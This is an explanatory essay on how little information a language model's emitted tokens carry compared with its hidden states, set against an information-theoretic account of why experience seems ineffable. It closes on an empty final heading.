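# How narrow the output channel of a language model really is

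## What a language model computes and what it emits

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a short routine picks one, and the computation runs again on the text with that token added. Inside the network, each token corresponds to a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with thousands of entries, but each step outputs only one token.

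On that description, a model computes a great deal and outputs very little. Some explanations of why experience seems impossible to put into words rely on a gap like this, and their proponents have applied them to artificial networks too. The size of the gap depends on what one measures, and people tend to confuse three questions: how many bits leave the model, who can decode them, and whether the decoded result counts as a report.

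### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the model, its training and its use in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode, and this section follows its order of steps.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits the word "Tokenization" into two tokens, numbers 30,642 and 1,634. The word "is" and the space before it form one token, and the number 677 becomes two. Vocabularies have grown since then. Meta's Llama 2 had 32,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,256, and OpenAI's GPT-4o has 200,019, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025).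 A larger vocabulary lets each token cover more text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.94 characters per token for Llama 3 on a sample of English, against 3.17 for Llama 2.

The model then looks up a vector for each ID in a table learned during training. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries, a number called the hidden dimension, d. The vectors pass through this model's 32 layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at every position in the text. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 32,000 hidden states.

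In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network works on each position separately. For attention, the layer computes three shorter vectors from each hidden state, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by taking inner products. It turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses the weighted sum of the value vectors to update the hidden state. A mask blocks later positions, so the hidden state at position 500 can depend only on the first 500 tokens.

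### From the last layer to a token

The model predicts the next token from one vector, the final hidden state h at the last position. The output matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of h. In Llama-3.1-8B, W has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns, about 525 million numbers. Multiplying W by h gives the logit vector z = Wh. Each of its 128,256 entries is the score of one token, the inner product of that token's row with h.

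In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write the whole model as softmax(W · g(prompt)), where g computes the final hidden state and W maps it to one score per vocabulary token. They point out that the hidden state's dimension d is much smaller than the vocabulary size V, so the V scores are always computed from only d numbers.

The softmax turns the score z_i of each token i into a probability, exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The probabilities are all positive and sum to one.

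Apart from small rounding differences between machines, the computation up to this point is deterministic. The routine then draws a token at random from the probabilities, and a setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode raises each probability to the power 1/τ, rescales, and draws from the result. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 percent, and all others are negligible. At τ = 1 these probabilities stay the same, and at τ = 0.5 they become about 73, 18, 4.5 and 4.5 percent. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the routine always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time.

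### What one step leaves for the next

The new token is added to the input, and the model computes again. In Phuong and Hutter's version of this loop, only the text passes from one step to the next, and the program reruns the whole transformer on the longer sequence each time. The model therefore doesn't have to rebuild its state from the new token alone, because it also computes from all the earlier text.

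A language model can use more of its earlier computation than the tokens it emitted, because attention at a new position reads directly from the hidden states at all earlier positions. A fresh run rebuilds those states. Working software instead keeps the keys and values of every earlier position in memory, in a key-value cache, and computes only the new position. For Llama-3.1-8B, the published dimensions imply a key and a value of 1,024 entries each per layer and position. Over 32 layers, at 16 bits per entry, the cache holds about 1.05 million bits for each token of text, compared with the 17 bits needed for the emitted token.

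So within a run, the token is a small part of what later steps can use. The one exception is the final hidden state, which is usually where the intuition about narrowness starts. Later positions can't attend to this vector because no layer sits above the last one. It is used only to produce the logit vector, so any information it holds that the lower layers don't can affect the rest of the run only through the chosen token.

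Both versions of the loop emit the same text. The cache saves computation, and everything in it can be computed from the weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the tokens so far.

### Bits, entropy and what processing can do

Comparing a vector with a token requires a common unit, and the usual one is the bit, from information theory. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) founded that field and treated communication as the problem of reproducing at one point a message selected at another. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads.

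Entropy, written H(X), is the average number of bits needed to identify which of several possibilities occurred. To compute it, take log₂(1/p) for each possibility and average, weighting each by its probability p. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits. The survey *Quantum Computing* gives the example of a die that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. Its entropy is only 2.16 bits because its result is easier to guess. With N possibilities, the entropy is at most log₂ N, which it reaches only when all of them are equally likely.

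Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. If X is the roll of a fair die and Y is whether the roll is even or odd, knowing Y leaves three equally likely faces, so H(X|Y) is about 1.58 bits. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, which here is exactly 1 bit.

The data-processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y), so processing cannot add information about the source. For example, someone who knows only that a fair die came up even cannot tell a third person more than 1 bit about the roll. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) makes explicit that the inequality holds for random processing as well as for fixed rules, so it also covers sampling a token. The prompt, final hidden state, logit vector and token form such a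 chain, so a single token cannot carry more information about the prompt than the final hidden state does.

Mutual information measures what a decoder could learn about X from Y if it knew everything relevant about how Y came from X and had unlimited time to work it out. Actual readers have limited knowledge and time. A translated letter contains no more information than the original, but a reader who does not know the original language learns far more from the translation. What matters to such a reader is usable information, the amount that a decoder with given knowledge and computing power can extract, and processing can increase it.

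### The ratio for Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B is a convenient example because its weights are public and researchers use it often. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) lists it with 32 layers, a hidden dimension d = 4,096 and a vocabulary size V = 128,256. Meta's own paper gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and code from the neural-network library PyTorch reserves another 256 for special purposes such as marking the end of a message. The example code on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model page loads the model with 16 bits per number.

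One final hidden state therefore takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits to store, which is an upper limit on the information it can carry. One token can carry at most log₂ 128,256 = 16.97 bits. The ratio of these two limits is about 3,860 to 1.

The same arithmetic for other models, at 16 bits per entry throughout, gives the following.

| Model | d | V | Nominal size of one hidden state (bits) | Most bits per token | Ratio |
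|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 128,256 | 32,768 | 16.97 | 1,930 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2,880 | 201,088 | 46,080 | 17.62 | 2,620 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 151,936 | 65,536 | 17.21 | 3,810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 65,536 | 16.97 | 3,860 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16,384 | 128,256 | 262,144 | 16.97 | 15,450 |

The gap between the vector a model computes and the token it emits is wider in larger models. Doubling d doubles the size of the vector, while doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit to the token, so no realistic vocabulary will close the gap.

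This ratio puts the intuition about the narrow channel into numbers, but it needs testing because storage size is different from information carried. A disk full of zeros takes up as much space as a disk full of photographs. By the data-processing inequality, the final hidden state can't carry more information than the prompt it is computed from. Llama-3.1-8B has only 128,256 possible one-token prompts, so after one token its final hidden state can take at most 128,256 different values. Its entropy is then at most 16.97 bits, no more than a single token can carry, although it fills 65,536 bits of memory. Each further token in the prompt raises this limit by another 16.97 bits, and the vector's nominal size becomes the tighter limit only when the prompt reaches about 3,860 tokens.

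The capacity measured in experiments is also well below the nominal figure. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, start from the same division of vector size by bits per token. They recovered about 4,900 bits from one input vector of Llama-3.1-8B, about 7 percent of what the storage would allow.

### Four candidates for the channel

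The ratio also depends on what counts as the output. Dividing by 16.97 assumes that the channel is one token, which is the narrowest choice available, but a chatbot user reads more than one token.

The full logit vector is a wider candidate. Storing it at 16 bits per score would take about 2.05 million bits, some 31 times the size of the final hidden state. But every score is computed from that hidden state and a fixed matrix, so the logit vector cannot contain more information about the prompt than the hidden state does, and the ceiling remains 65,536 bits. Outsiders also rarely see the full vector. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model in 2024 whose interface returned it, though some providers returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, for the few most likely tokens.

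A long text can carry at most 16.97 bits per token, so its ceiling passes the nominal size of a final hidden state after about 3,860 tokens, or some 15,000 characters at the English rate. Ordinary prose would have to be a good deal longer, because most of its tokens are fairly predictable from the ones before and so carry few bits. Only a text that looked like random tokens would reach the ceiling. A long text also comes from thousands of different final hidden states, one for each token, and its bits need not all be about the same state.

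The last candidate is the text together with the weights. Someone with the full transcript (prompt and output) and a copy of the model can rerun the computation and recover every hidden state at every layer and position, apart from rounding differences. For Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states take about 2.1 million bits of storage per position, and the text takes 17. Given the transcript and the weights, the conditional entropy of the hidden states is zero, so in Shannon's sense the text has lost nothing. A reader without a copy of the model can't rebuild any of those vectors from the same transcript.

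## Ineffability as information lost between state and report

Philosophers call a state ineffable when nobody can put its whole content into words. Their usual example is conscious experience, such as the look of a particular red, and some conclude from its ineffability that no physical account of the brain could be complete. In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (2023; published in *Neuroscience of Consciousness* in 2024), Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues try to explain ineffability physically. They argue that experiences seem to go beyond words because the brain loses information between having an experience and describing it.

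### Richness and loss in bits

In this account, richness is the entropy H(X) of a state X, and ineffability is the conditional entropy H(X|Y) of that state given the report Y.

Suppose a person sees one of 1,024 equally likely photographs and describes it with one of 16 words, each of which fits 64 photographs. The richness is 10 bits, the word conveys 4 of them, and the ineffability is the remaining 6. A longer description that fits only 8 photographs lowers the ineffability to 3 bits, and one that fits a single photograph lowers it to zero. So a state can be partly communicable and partly ineffable in this sense.

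Entropy depends on how probable each possible state was, not on what any of them is like. A screen of random static has very high entropy, though few people would call watching it a rich experience. Ji and colleagues accept that entropy does not depend on the meaning or structure of individual states, which is one reason they later introduce another measure.

### From trajectory to attractor to words

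To find where the loss happens, Ji and colleagues describe the brain as a dynamical system. Its state at any moment is a list of numbers, one activity level per neuron. As the activity changes, the state traces a path, or trajectory, through a space with one dimension per neuron. In some regions of this space, the state settles into an attractor, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, and stays there until new input or noise pushes it out. The region that leads to an attractor is its basin. Basins don't overlap, so a single symbol can name the attractor the brain has reached.

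In Ji and colleagues' model, sensory input drives many specialized processes in the brain, which in turn drive a trajectory X in working memory. The trajectory settles near an attractor A, from which the speaker produces a verbal message M. The experience S is some fixed function of the trajectory, but they leave open whether it corresponds to the whole trajectory, the passing states or only the attractor. They take the link between attractor and speech from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a limited store that broadcasts to the rest of the brain. In that theory, a pattern has to last roughly a tenth of a second before other processes can use it. Ji and colleagues infer that speech and long-term memory receive the attractor and never the trajectory.

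A trajectory X determines the attractor A it ends in, so H(A|X) = 0. Many trajectories end in the same attractor, so H(X|A) is greater than zero. Since H(X) = H(A) + H(X|A), the attractor has less entropy than the trajectory. With 8 equally likely attractors and 1,024 equally likely trajectories leading to each, the trajectory has 13 bits of entropy and the attractor has 3.

The message depends on the experience only through the attractor, so the data-processing inequality applies: M can't carry more information about S than A does. If the speaker has two words, each covering four attractors, the message supplies 1 bit and leaves 12 of the trajectory's 13 bits unknown. A speaker with a different word for each of the eight attractors would lose nothing at this step, which the inequality allows because it only rules out a gain. Ji and colleagues assume that language does lose information, because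 a few words can take far fewer values than a snapshot of working memory. They point out that an experience would then be somewhat ineffable even if it were only the attractor.

How much information is lost when neural activity settles into an attractor depends on what one wants to know. Ji and colleagues cite recordings from the auditory cortex of mice by Bathellier and colleagues (2012), who found that each local group of neurons had one to three response patterns, with abrupt switches between them. A simple classifier given only each group's pattern identified the sound 86.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent when given the full activity. The detail within each pattern carried information about the neural state but added almost nothing to the classifier's accuracy in identifying the sound.

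### Eight bits per character against 100 billion neurons

Ji and colleagues illustrate how narrow language is by noting that n characters from an alphabet of 256 need at most 8n bits, whereas the activity of up to about 100 billion neurons determines the state of the brain. At one bit per neuron, a message would need 12.5 billion characters to match a single moment of that activity, which is about two billion words, or about 26 years of speech at 150 words a minute.

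This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it sets a limit in bits against a count of neurons. Nobody knows the entropy of the brain's states, which would be far below one bit per neuron if neurons mostly fire in coordinated patterns. It also sets language against the whole brain, but if speech has access only to the attractor, words need to match only the attractor. Ji and colleagues describe working memory as holding a handful of items. Four letters carry about 19 bits, and a person can say them in two seconds. On those figures, the brain loses most of the information before any of it is put into words. Ji and colleagues do allow for attractors with a more complex shape than a single point, which could hold more information, and more could then be lost in putting it into words.

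The saying that a picture is worth a thousand words doesn't by itself make a picture ineffable because, as Ji and colleagues also concede, "one can say a thousand words". The 8n in their comparison grows with every character the speaker adds.

### A measure for two people

Entropy requires a probability for every possible state. This is reasonable within one brain, whose connections fix how often it enters each state, but a listener doesn't know the speaker's probabilities. For communication between people, Ji and colleagues therefore prefer Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a state x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program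 that prints x given y as input. The richness of a state is then K(x), and its ineffability is K(x|y), where y is the report.

Averaged over all states, K(x) is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most the length of a program that describes the probabilities, plus a constant. The excess arises because K(x), unlike the entropy, is defined without reference to how likely each state is.

Ji and colleagues have another reason for switching from conditional entropy to conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that whenever Alice thinks and talks about tennis, Bob almost always thinks about Beethoven. Someone who knew this pairing could infer Alice's thought from Bob's, so the conditional entropy is low. But Bob's thought of Beethoven does little to help construct a thought of tennis, so the conditional Kolmogorov complexity is high. Ji and colleagues consider the second measure closer to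 what people mean by ineffability.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every state, so nobody could calculate the loss for an actual conversation. Kolmogorov complexity also measures a program's length but not its running time, so a state can count as easy to reconstruct even if the reconstruction would take longer than a lifetime. In that respect it is no closer than Shannon's measure to the information a real listener can use.

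### Speaker and listener

A listener who has Alice's message but knows nothing about her brain has to specify her experience from scratch, as one point in a space with an enormous number of dimensions. A listener who knows how her brain works only has to pick out one of the experiences that would lead her to produce that message. If there are 1,024 equally likely ones, that takes 10 more bits. Ji and colleagues expect the first listener to need far more information than the second, and they suggest that this difference is behind the feeling that descriptions never come close to an experience. But even the first listener needs only a finite number of bits, so on this account every experience is describable in principle.

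Real listeners fall between these extremes, because Bob's brain resembles Alice's to some degree. Write p_A for the probabilities with which Alice's brain enters its various states, and p_B for Bob's. Ji and colleagues show that the average number of bits Bob still needs after hearing the message m satisfies

H(S|m) ≤ average K(s | m, p_B) ≤ H(S|m) + K(p_A | p_B) + c,

where c is a constant. H(S|m) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows Alice's probabilities exactly. K(p_A | p_B) measures how different the two are, as the length of the shortest program that turns a description of Bob's probabilities into one of Alice's. If H(S|m) is 50 bits and the difference between them comes to 1,000 bits, Bob needs between 50 and about 1,050 more bits. A listener with a brain just like Alice's needs about 50.

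Ji and colleagues take this as support for the common view that people communicate their experiences more easily to others like themselves. They prove only that a greater difference between the speakers raises the upper bound on the loss, which need not raise the loss itself. If Bob differs from Alice only in ways that don't affect this message, he needs no more bits than her twin would. But if Bob needs far more than H(S|m) bits, his brain must be very different from hers.

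Ji and colleagues apply the result to philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson argued that she learns something when she first sees red, so there must be facts beyond the physical ones. They reply that Mary already knew all the facts, but her brain differed from the brains of people who see color, and memorizing how a brain responds to red doesn't make one's own brain respond that way.

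A language model's weights correspond to Alice's brain connections. No two people have identical brain connections, but two copies of one model have identical weights, so K(p_A | p_B) is close to zero for them.

### The view that sensations have too little structure

Mary's case also points to a different idea of ineffability. Zoltan Jakab calls an experience ineffable if no description could give that experience to someone who has never had it. He holds that qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, are ineffable because they have no inner structure for words to describe. This explanation does not involve a narrow channel. Metzinger and Walde describe and criticize it in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*.

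According to Jakab, a description can lead a listener to imagine a new experience only if the experience has separable parts that the listener already knows and can name. "A blue triangle" works for anyone who has seen blue and knows what a triangle is. Orange has red and yellow as parts. Unmixed red has no parts that a person could experience separately, since nobody sees a hue without some brightness and saturation, so a description can convey only that it is unmixed. Such an experience indicates that something is present in the world, as a warning light does, without representing its structure.

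The two accounts disagree about the simplest cases. If someone can see only the four pure hues of red, yellow, green and blue, all equally likely, the richness is 2 bits and one word names the hue exactly, so Ji and colleagues' measure gives an ineffability of zero. On Jakab's definition all four hues remain ineffable, because none of the words could give the experience to a person blind from birth. Extra words would reduce any loss that Ji and colleagues measure, but not the ineffability Jakab has in mind.

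Metzinger and Walde share Jakab's starting point but doubt that missing structure makes colors ineffable. If red did have parts, words could describe how they fit together, but the parts would raise the same problem, and so would their parts. Metzinger and Walde also dispute that any color experience can stand alone as a basic unit. When one uniform color fills a person's whole visual field, the color usually fades within three to six minutes. In one study, 5 of 16 observers reported that visual experience stopped completely. The two think a color is an aspect of a whole perceived scene, and that the mind doesn't build scenes out of separate colors.

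People can tell two very similar shades of turquoise apart side by side, but after a short break they can't tell which of the two they are looking at. Drawing on the philosopher Diana Raffman, Metzinger and Walde conclude that people can distinguish thousands of shades by direct comparison but can reliably recognize only the four pure hues from memory. Because nobody can form a lasting concept of a particular shade, nobody can think about it later, let alone describe it.

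This looks like a loss between perception and memory, the step from trajectory to attractor in Ji and colleagues' chain. With 4,000 equally likely shades, perception would supply about 12 bits and memory of the four pure hues would keep 2. The 10 bits lost are fewer than a single token can carry, yet the person has no words for the shade. So the number of bits lost may be a poor guide to whether people find an experience ineffable.

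### What the account needs in order to predict reports from a language model

Ji and colleagues mention artificial networks only briefly. They describe an experiment by Sussillo and Barak (2013), who trained a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other, to remember the latest of two possible signals on each of three channels. The trained network formed eight attractors, one for each combination of signals. Ji and colleagues also compare a spoken message with a word's ID number in a language model, which carries no information about the vector the model has learned for that word unless you have the model's table to look it up. They add that attention in artificial networks loses a lot of information.

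None of this concerns what a language model says about its own states. *Now is the time*, a later paper that restates the account, extends it only to communication between people. Bengio and Elmoznino have since written about AI consciousness in *Science*, but according to the blog post *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, their article is about the risks of believing that AI systems are conscious.

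Extending the account to a language model takes more than a loss of information. A camera loses information when it compresses a photograph, but it doesn't report that anything was beyond words. Ji and colleagues suggest that an attractor could encode the size of its own basin, which measures how many different trajectories it stands for. A speaker could then correctly report that there was more to the experience without being able to say what. A language model would need something in its hidden states that plays the same role. Its training text also includes many people calling their experiences indescribable, so it could say the same even if no information had been lost.

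Even if a model tracks its own information loss, the account predicts reports of ineffability only if the state is rich, the report is narrow, and the speaker cannot make up for the loss by saying more.

A large vector doesn't necessarily carry much information, since its entropy can't exceed that of the text it was computed from. Which state the report is about also matters, because the final hidden state at one position, all the hidden states in a run, and a particular feature of them can have very different entropies.

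A single token is a narrow report. At temperature zero, choosing the most probable token divides the possible final hidden states into at most one region per token in the vocabulary, much as basins divide the states of a brain. Over longer texts, the report's capacity comes fairly close to the size of the state, which seemed hopeless for the brain. The most information a few thousand tokens can carry already reaches the nominal size of one final hidden state.

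Saying more might not help people describe what they saw, because they may already have lost the details. In an experiment by Sperling (1960), participants briefly saw a grid of characters and then received a cue to report one row. They could report whichever row the cue picked, about four characters, but afterwards could not report the others, although they were sure they had seen more. Ji and colleagues interpret this as working memory holding the cued row, a summary of the grid and an estimate of what the summary left out. Participants had plenty of time to speak, but the rest of the grid was gone. How much people can recover by describing a scene freely remains in dispute. *More than words* (Hirschhorn and Mudrik, 2024) examines free verbal reports as an alternative to experiments that restrict participants' answers.

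A language model doesn't lose information in this way, because its later steps can still draw on most of what it computed before the first word. If a model says more and still doesn't make up the loss, there must be another reason, such as its later words being about something else.

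## How much one emitted token says about the state behind it

A token from Llama-3.1-8B can convey at most log₂ V = 16.97 bits about the model's state, where V = 128,256 is the vocabulary size. It conveys that much only if the reader considers all tokens equally likely beforehand and the state completely determines which one is emitted. In ordinary text, tokens aren't equally likely because only a few make sense at most points in a sentence. Sampling also makes the choice partly random, so the state doesn't completely determine it.

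### Separating the message from the draw

Write S for the state and T for the token. The total uncertainty about the pair is the same whichever of them one learns first, so H(S) + H(T|S) = H(T) + H(S|T). Rearranging gives the information that the token provides about the state:

I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T) = H(T) − H(T|S).

H(T) is the token's entropy for a reader who doesn't know the state, and H(T|S) is the entropy that remains for a reader who does. H(T|S) comes only from the random draw of the token, which could come out differently from the same state, so this part of the entropy carries no information about the state.

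Suppose a model is in one of two equally likely states, A and B. It says "yes" with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B, and otherwise says "no". Without knowing the state, a reader finds the two words equally likely, so the token's entropy, H(T), is 1 bit. If the reader knows the state, the token is a 90/10 draw with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The token therefore carries about 0.53 bits about the state. The reader's uncertainty about the state falls by the same amount, since after a "yes" the reader should be 90 percent sure of state A, which leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit.

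If the routine always picks the most probable token, "yes" identifies state A and "no" identifies state B, so the token carries the full 1 bit. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.9 probability rises to about 0.988 and the token carries about 0.9 bits.

Removing the randomness can also destroy information. If state B produces "yes" with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1, the most probable token is "yes" in both states and doesn't distinguish them, but a sampled token still carries about 0.09 bits of information about the state.

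How much of the randomness in sampling counts as noise also depends on the reader. A computer samples a token by comparing a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 with the token probabilities. In the original example, the computer could output "yes" whenever the number is below 0.9 in state A, or below 0.1 in state B. A reader who knows the number can identify the state from the token if the number is between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise learns nothing from the token. For this reader, the token gives 0.8 bits of information about the state on average, instead of 0.53.

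### Entropies of real tokens

Researchers can compute H(T|S) for a real model directly, because the softmax output at each position gives the probability of every token. They can also measure how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave passages of real text to four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. At each position they recorded the code length, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next in the text. The average code length is the number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model's predictions.

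On web pages and Wikipedia, the code length kept falling as the models saw more context, up to about 10,000 characters. Poetry was harder to predict, and its code length seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues conclude that the entropy of some kinds of text must be less than half a bit per character. One of their models, OLMo 2 1B, averages 4.79 characters per token on web text, so less than half a bit per character means less than 2.4 bits per token. With its vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, a token could carry at most 16.6 bits.

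Kuratov and colleagues give a figure of the same order for books. A single vector supplied 4,866 bits for up to 1,568 tokens of a book, or roughly 3 bits per token. For random words, a single vector supplied 4,541 bits for 792 tokens, or nearly 6 bits per token.

Models are often more certain about their own text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) reports a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Its base-2 logarithm gives the bits per token. In a story-writing test, a base model, trained only to continue text, had a branching factor of 4.05, or about 2.0 bits per token. Training on example responses lowered it to 2.35, and training on preferences between responses lowered it further to 2.17, or about 1.1 bits. These values are slightly too low for plain sampling because Yang and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens, up to a total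 probability of 90 percent.

The entropy also tends to fall as a response gets longer. Yang and colleagues saw this even when the prompt was a string of random characters, and found that inserting unexpected text raised the entropy again.

### Reasoning models and the uneven spread

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which means it writes a long intermediate text before answering. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of 115 million tokens in its reasoning. Recurring phrases such as "Let me reconsider" made up 15.2 percent of the tokens. The remaining tokens had an average entropy of 1.27 bits, about 7 percent of the 17.2-bit ceiling. Once a recurring phrase had begun, its later tokens were mostly easier to predict. In phrases of 16 or more tokens, these later tokens had an entropy of about 0.27 bits, 79 percent lower than that of tokens outside the phrases.

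Yang and colleagues found lower values on multiple-choice science questions, using a temperature of 0.6 and the same 90 percent cutoff. The base model Llama-3.1-8B had about 0.43 bits per token, and two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had about 0.30 bits. The lower temperature accounts for part of the difference from QwQ-32B, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

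Reinforcement learning usually lowers the entropy, because it makes successful choices more probable. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. The paper does not give the unit. If it is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits, the final value is about 0.1 bits per token.

Entropy doesn't have to fall during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The training method limits how much it rewards an increase in a token's probability, and raising that limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability made the entropy rise during training. A reasoning model's entropy therefore depends on how it was trained as well as on the task.

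Entropy is also spread unevenly across tokens, which an average doesn't show. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B generated on competition mathematics problems at a temperature of 1. About half of the tokens (50.64 percent) had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672, or 0.97 bits if the figures are in nats. *DLER* (2025) reports the same skew in three other reasoning models.

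Low-entropy tokens often finished a word or filled in part of a formula. High-entropy tokens, which Wang and colleagues call forks, tended to be words like "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions. Reinforcement learning barely changed where the forks occurred. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87 percent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy after training were also in the top fifth for the base model. Lowering the temperature only at the forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the other tokens.

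### What a reader learns from a confident token

Wang, Zhao, Yang and their colleagues measured only the noise term, H(T|S), because they computed entropy from the probabilities at a known state. How much a reader can learn about the state from one token also depends on H(T), which depends on what the reader already knows.

Suppose a model has worked out that the next digit of an answer is 7 and gives it a probability close to 1, while the reader considers all ten digits equally likely. The token then carries about 3.3 bits about the state, with almost no noise. If the model is instead finishing a word that the reader could have finished too, the token gives the reader almost no information. The model's softmax entropy is near zero in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the reader learns from the token.

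For a reader who can rerun the model on the transcript, H(T) equals H(T|S), so the token carries zero bits about the state, and its 1.27 bits come only from the random draw. A reader without the weights might face 3 bits of uncertainty about the same token, and 1.73 of those bits would be about the state.

According to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers disagree about which tokens matter in a reasoning text. Some treat high-entropy tokens as the points where real deliberation happens, and others treat low-entropy tokens as the ones that carry the meaning. At a high-entropy token, the model's state leaves several choices open and sampling picks one. The chosen token can change everything that follows while giving relatively little information about the state that produced it.

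### From bits per token to bits per second

A rate per second also depends on how fast the model generates tokens. The following figures assume 50 tokens per second. Actual speeds vary with the model and the hardware, and the rates scale in proportion.

| Text | Bits per token | Bits per second at 50 tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for Llama-3.1-8B | 16.97 | 849 | log₂ V |
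| Real web text, with long context | under 2.4 | under 120 | Scheibner and colleagues |
| Stories by a base model | 2.0 | 101 | Yang and colleagues |
| Stories after preference training | 1.1 | 56 | Yang and colleagues |
| Reasoning by QwQ-32B, outside recurring phrases | 1.27 | 64 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Science questions, models imitating DeepSeek-R1, temperature 0.6 | 0.30 | 15 | Yang and colleagues |

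Apart from the ceiling, these rates measure the new information that text gives a reader who can predict it as well as the model does. They don't measure information about the model's state, which would be zero for that reader. A reader who predicts less well gets more bits from the same text.

### Comparison with human speech and behavior

Estimates for people depend on the same assumptions. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second. The estimate is based on how many different actions a person could have carried out in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. An advanced typist copying a manuscript makes 10 keystrokes per second. The paper uses an estimate from Shannon's later work that English carries about 1 bit per character, which gives the typist a rate of 10 bits per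 second. How hard the typist presses each key counts as noise because it doesn't change the text.

They get similar figures for tasks that don't involve language. A competitor who memorizes a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds takes in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorizing a shuffled deck of cards works out to 17.7 bits per second, and the record for memorizing binary digits over five minutes works out to 4.9.

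For speech, Zheng and Meister calculate 13 bits per second from a comfortable narration speed of 160 words per minute. Their table also lists an estimate of 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, from Coupé and colleagues (2019), who multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, given the one before it. A listener who has followed the whole sentence can predict the next syllable much better than one who knows only the previous syllable, so the same speech carries fewer bits for that listener.

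Context has a large enough effect to explain most of the gap. A speaker at 160 words per minute produces about 13 characters per second, so 39 bits per second would require about 3 bits per character. Zheng and Meister assume 1 bit. Scheibner and colleagues estimate less than half a bit from long contexts, which would put the rate under 7 bits per second. Their estimate comes from written text, and speech may be less predictable.

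The figure of under 7 bits per second is the closest match to the token entropies, since both assume a reader with long context. By that figure, QwQ-32B, at an assumed 50 tokens per second, emits about ten times as many bits per second as a person speaking. But it emits about 18 times as much text. At the pace of speech, 2.8 tokens per second, it would emit about 3.5 bits per second. Its text carries no more information per word than the English that people write.

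Random sampling also complicates the comparison with humans. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the human rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can eliminate each second. Under this definition, a model's sampling noise would count as output because a different token changes the text, while a typist's uneven keystrokes don't count because they leave the text the same. When a typist copies a manuscript, the keystrokes carry information about the manuscript because the typist doesn't choose the text, but a reasoning model's 64 bits per second could consist entirely of random choices.

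### Narrow compared with what

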